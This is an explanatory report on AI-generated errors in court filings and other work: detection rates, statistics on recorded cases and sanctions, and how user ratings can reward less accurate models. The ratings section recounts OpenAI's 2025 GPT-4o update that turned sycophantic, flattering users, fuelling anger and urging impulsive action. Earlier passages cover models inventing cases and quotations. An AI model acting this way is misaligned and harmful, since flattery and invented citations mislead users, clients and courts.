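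An invented case is one of the easiest legal errors to expose. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists what it takes to catch several other kinds. Liu and colleagues planted some of these in excerpts from old briefs and tested whether GPT-5 could find them with access to legal databases and the web.

| Error | What can reveal it | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
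| The case doesn't exist | A database search | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A database search | 97.1% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the decision | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | Official page numbers, which free databases often lack | 18.2% |
| The brief drops a strong argument or concedes too much | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Not tested |

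The last error is the most likely to stay hidden. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up. An opponent has good reason to expose an invented case, but no reason to mention that the other side has forgotten its best argument. The judge may not know the argument was available, and the client may lose and conclude that her case was weak.

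Courts therefore correct some of a chatbot's legal errors much better than others. A lawyer who gets through a hearing without complaint has good evidence that the cases she cited exist, but little evidence that the chatbot chose the right arguments.

### Why the count can't give an error rate

Several unknown quantities lie behind the number of cases in Charlotin's database:

Recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share with invented material × share of those that a court catches and writes about × share of those decisions that reach the database

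The count would double if twice as many people used AI with the same carelessness, or if judges caught careless use twice as often. It could also stay level while users became more careful, if more people used AI.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* nevertheless estimates a rate. Clio, which sells software to law firms, divided 955 recorded American cases by the roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, and got about one in 41,000. It warns that this includes only the errors that somebody caught. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI. If people used AI in a tenth of them, and one in twenty of the cases with invented material ended up in the database, the rate among cases prepared with AI would be 200 times higher, or about one in 200. Nobody knows the true figures, so this example only illustrates how far off the first estimate could be.

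Charlotin told reporters in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found. By November 2026, he thought there were not that many, all things considered. Both statements can be true, since even a large multiple of his count would be a tiny share of all court filings.

A better method is to examine everything, whether or not anyone has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 references in 2025 were to works that don't exist. Preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of these. One likely reason is that a reviewer gains almost nothing by looking up a reference, whereas an opponent in court might win by doing so.

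### Whether publicity and penalties have helped

After *Mata*, the software developer Simon Willison suspected that the story would spread widely and keep many lawyers from making the same mistake, a view he later called naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). In Vaquill's analysis, American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by 12 October.

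The judges in *Fletcher* also concluded that news stories, professional training and appeals from judges had not worked, and that the problem was getting worse. In 2024, their court had considered requiring anyone who used AI to certify that a human had checked the result, but it decided that existing rules were enough and posted a reminder on its website.

Many more lawyers now use AI, so the rise doesn't prove that they ignored the warnings. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The warnings may have made the average user more careful even though the total number of mistakes grew.

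The fines are probably too small to change much by themselves. Among the American lawyers' cases for which the database gives a sum, the median is $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. A lawyer who saw a 1% chance of paying $3,000 would expect to lose $30 on average, far less than an hour of her time is worth. By the reasoning of the checking threshold, she would need another reason to check, such as fear of public embarrassment or of losing her licence. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases.

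Penalties have even less effect on people without lawyers, who are the larger group. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges have not been imposing big fines on them. This seems fair, but it means the threat is mostly aimed at lawyers. Publicity may not reach people without lawyers either. Liu and colleagues found that the instructions courts give them don't mention AI, and many decisions are available only in paid databases, so some people could not check a citation even if they tried. Someone who goes to court only once also has little use for the lesson afterwards.

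The number of cases Charlotin logged began to fall in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter. That figure will rise, and the earlier ones may too as he finds more decisions. The fall may also reflect how people were using AI some time earlier, since the *Fletcher* fine came about five months after the brief.

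Charlotin credits the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, reliability has improved, but users may not have learned anything. Comparing cases involving lawyers with those involving people who represent themselves could help test this explanation. If penalties caused the fall, lawyers' cases should have fallen faster, because people who represent themselves have less to fear. If better technology caused it, cases should have fallen in both groups, although lawyers might still have gained more from tools that they pay for.

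Better technology could also reduce visible errors faster than hidden ones. The judges in *Fletcher* observed that the problem is now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases.

Suppose that 1,000 citations from an AI tool used to include 10 invented cases and 10 misdescribed ones, and that opponents and judges caught 90% of the invented cases and 30% of the misdescribed ones. They would have caught 12 of the 20 errors. If a better tool produces one invented case and eight misdescribed ones, they will catch about three of the nine errors at the same rates. The share of errors caught has fallen from 60% to 37%. The number caught has fallen by almost three quarters, while the actual number of errors has fallen by just over half, so lawyers who judge the tool by the complaints they hear will think it has improved more than it has.

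### Employers

Most work done with a chatbot never goes before a judge, and no opposing party has a reason to look for errors in it. An employer may be the only other person who looks at it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a reporter whose employer fired him for publishing quotations that AI had invented. Invented quotations are relatively easy to expose, because the people quoted know they didn't say them.

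Axios also cites a March 2026 paper on why service workers don't validate AI-generated content. The main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. This suggests that employees might check more of their work if a manager checked even some of it. But checking can use up the hours the tool saved, so a manager who adopted it to save time has a reason not to look too closely. She also sees only the finished memo, so she may miss an omission just as the employee did.

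### Ratings, and the update OpenAI withdrew

A chatbot's maker can correct the chatbot for everyone at once and can see patterns across millions of conversations that no single user could. But much of the information the maker gets is about how satisfied users are. ChatGPT's users, for example, can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but a user who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to give a thumbs-down for it.

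The less accurate of two models can therefore get better ratings. In an invented example, one version answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 150 wrong, and users notice 30 of the errors and mark them down. A second version responds "I don't know" to 100 of those 150 questions and gets the other 50 wrong, of which users notice 10. If half of the people who got no answer also mark it down, the second version receives 60 bad ratings and the first receives 30. A company that went by the ratings alone would choose the first version, which gives three times as many wrong answers.

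OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related failure. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. For this update, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

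OpenAI's automated tests looked good before it released the update, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI then corrected the problem quickly. It monitored early use, user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

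This is partly a success for correction by users, since their feedback helped to reveal the problem within days. But many people can recognise excessive flattery in an ordinary conversation. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at summarising contracts, users would have had much less to complain about, and the ratings might have stayed high for months.

OpenAI changed its release process as a result. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when users seem happy. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to give more weight to expert testers, who can look up the right answer or notice a change in tone that user ratings don't reflect, although they see far fewer conversations than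 users do.

Anthropic has since tried to get users to do more of the checking by offering an add-on that makes Claude suggest ways to verify its work after a complex task. Tests at a few companies suggested that pausing to check in this way helps, but Anthropic calls this evidence only directional.
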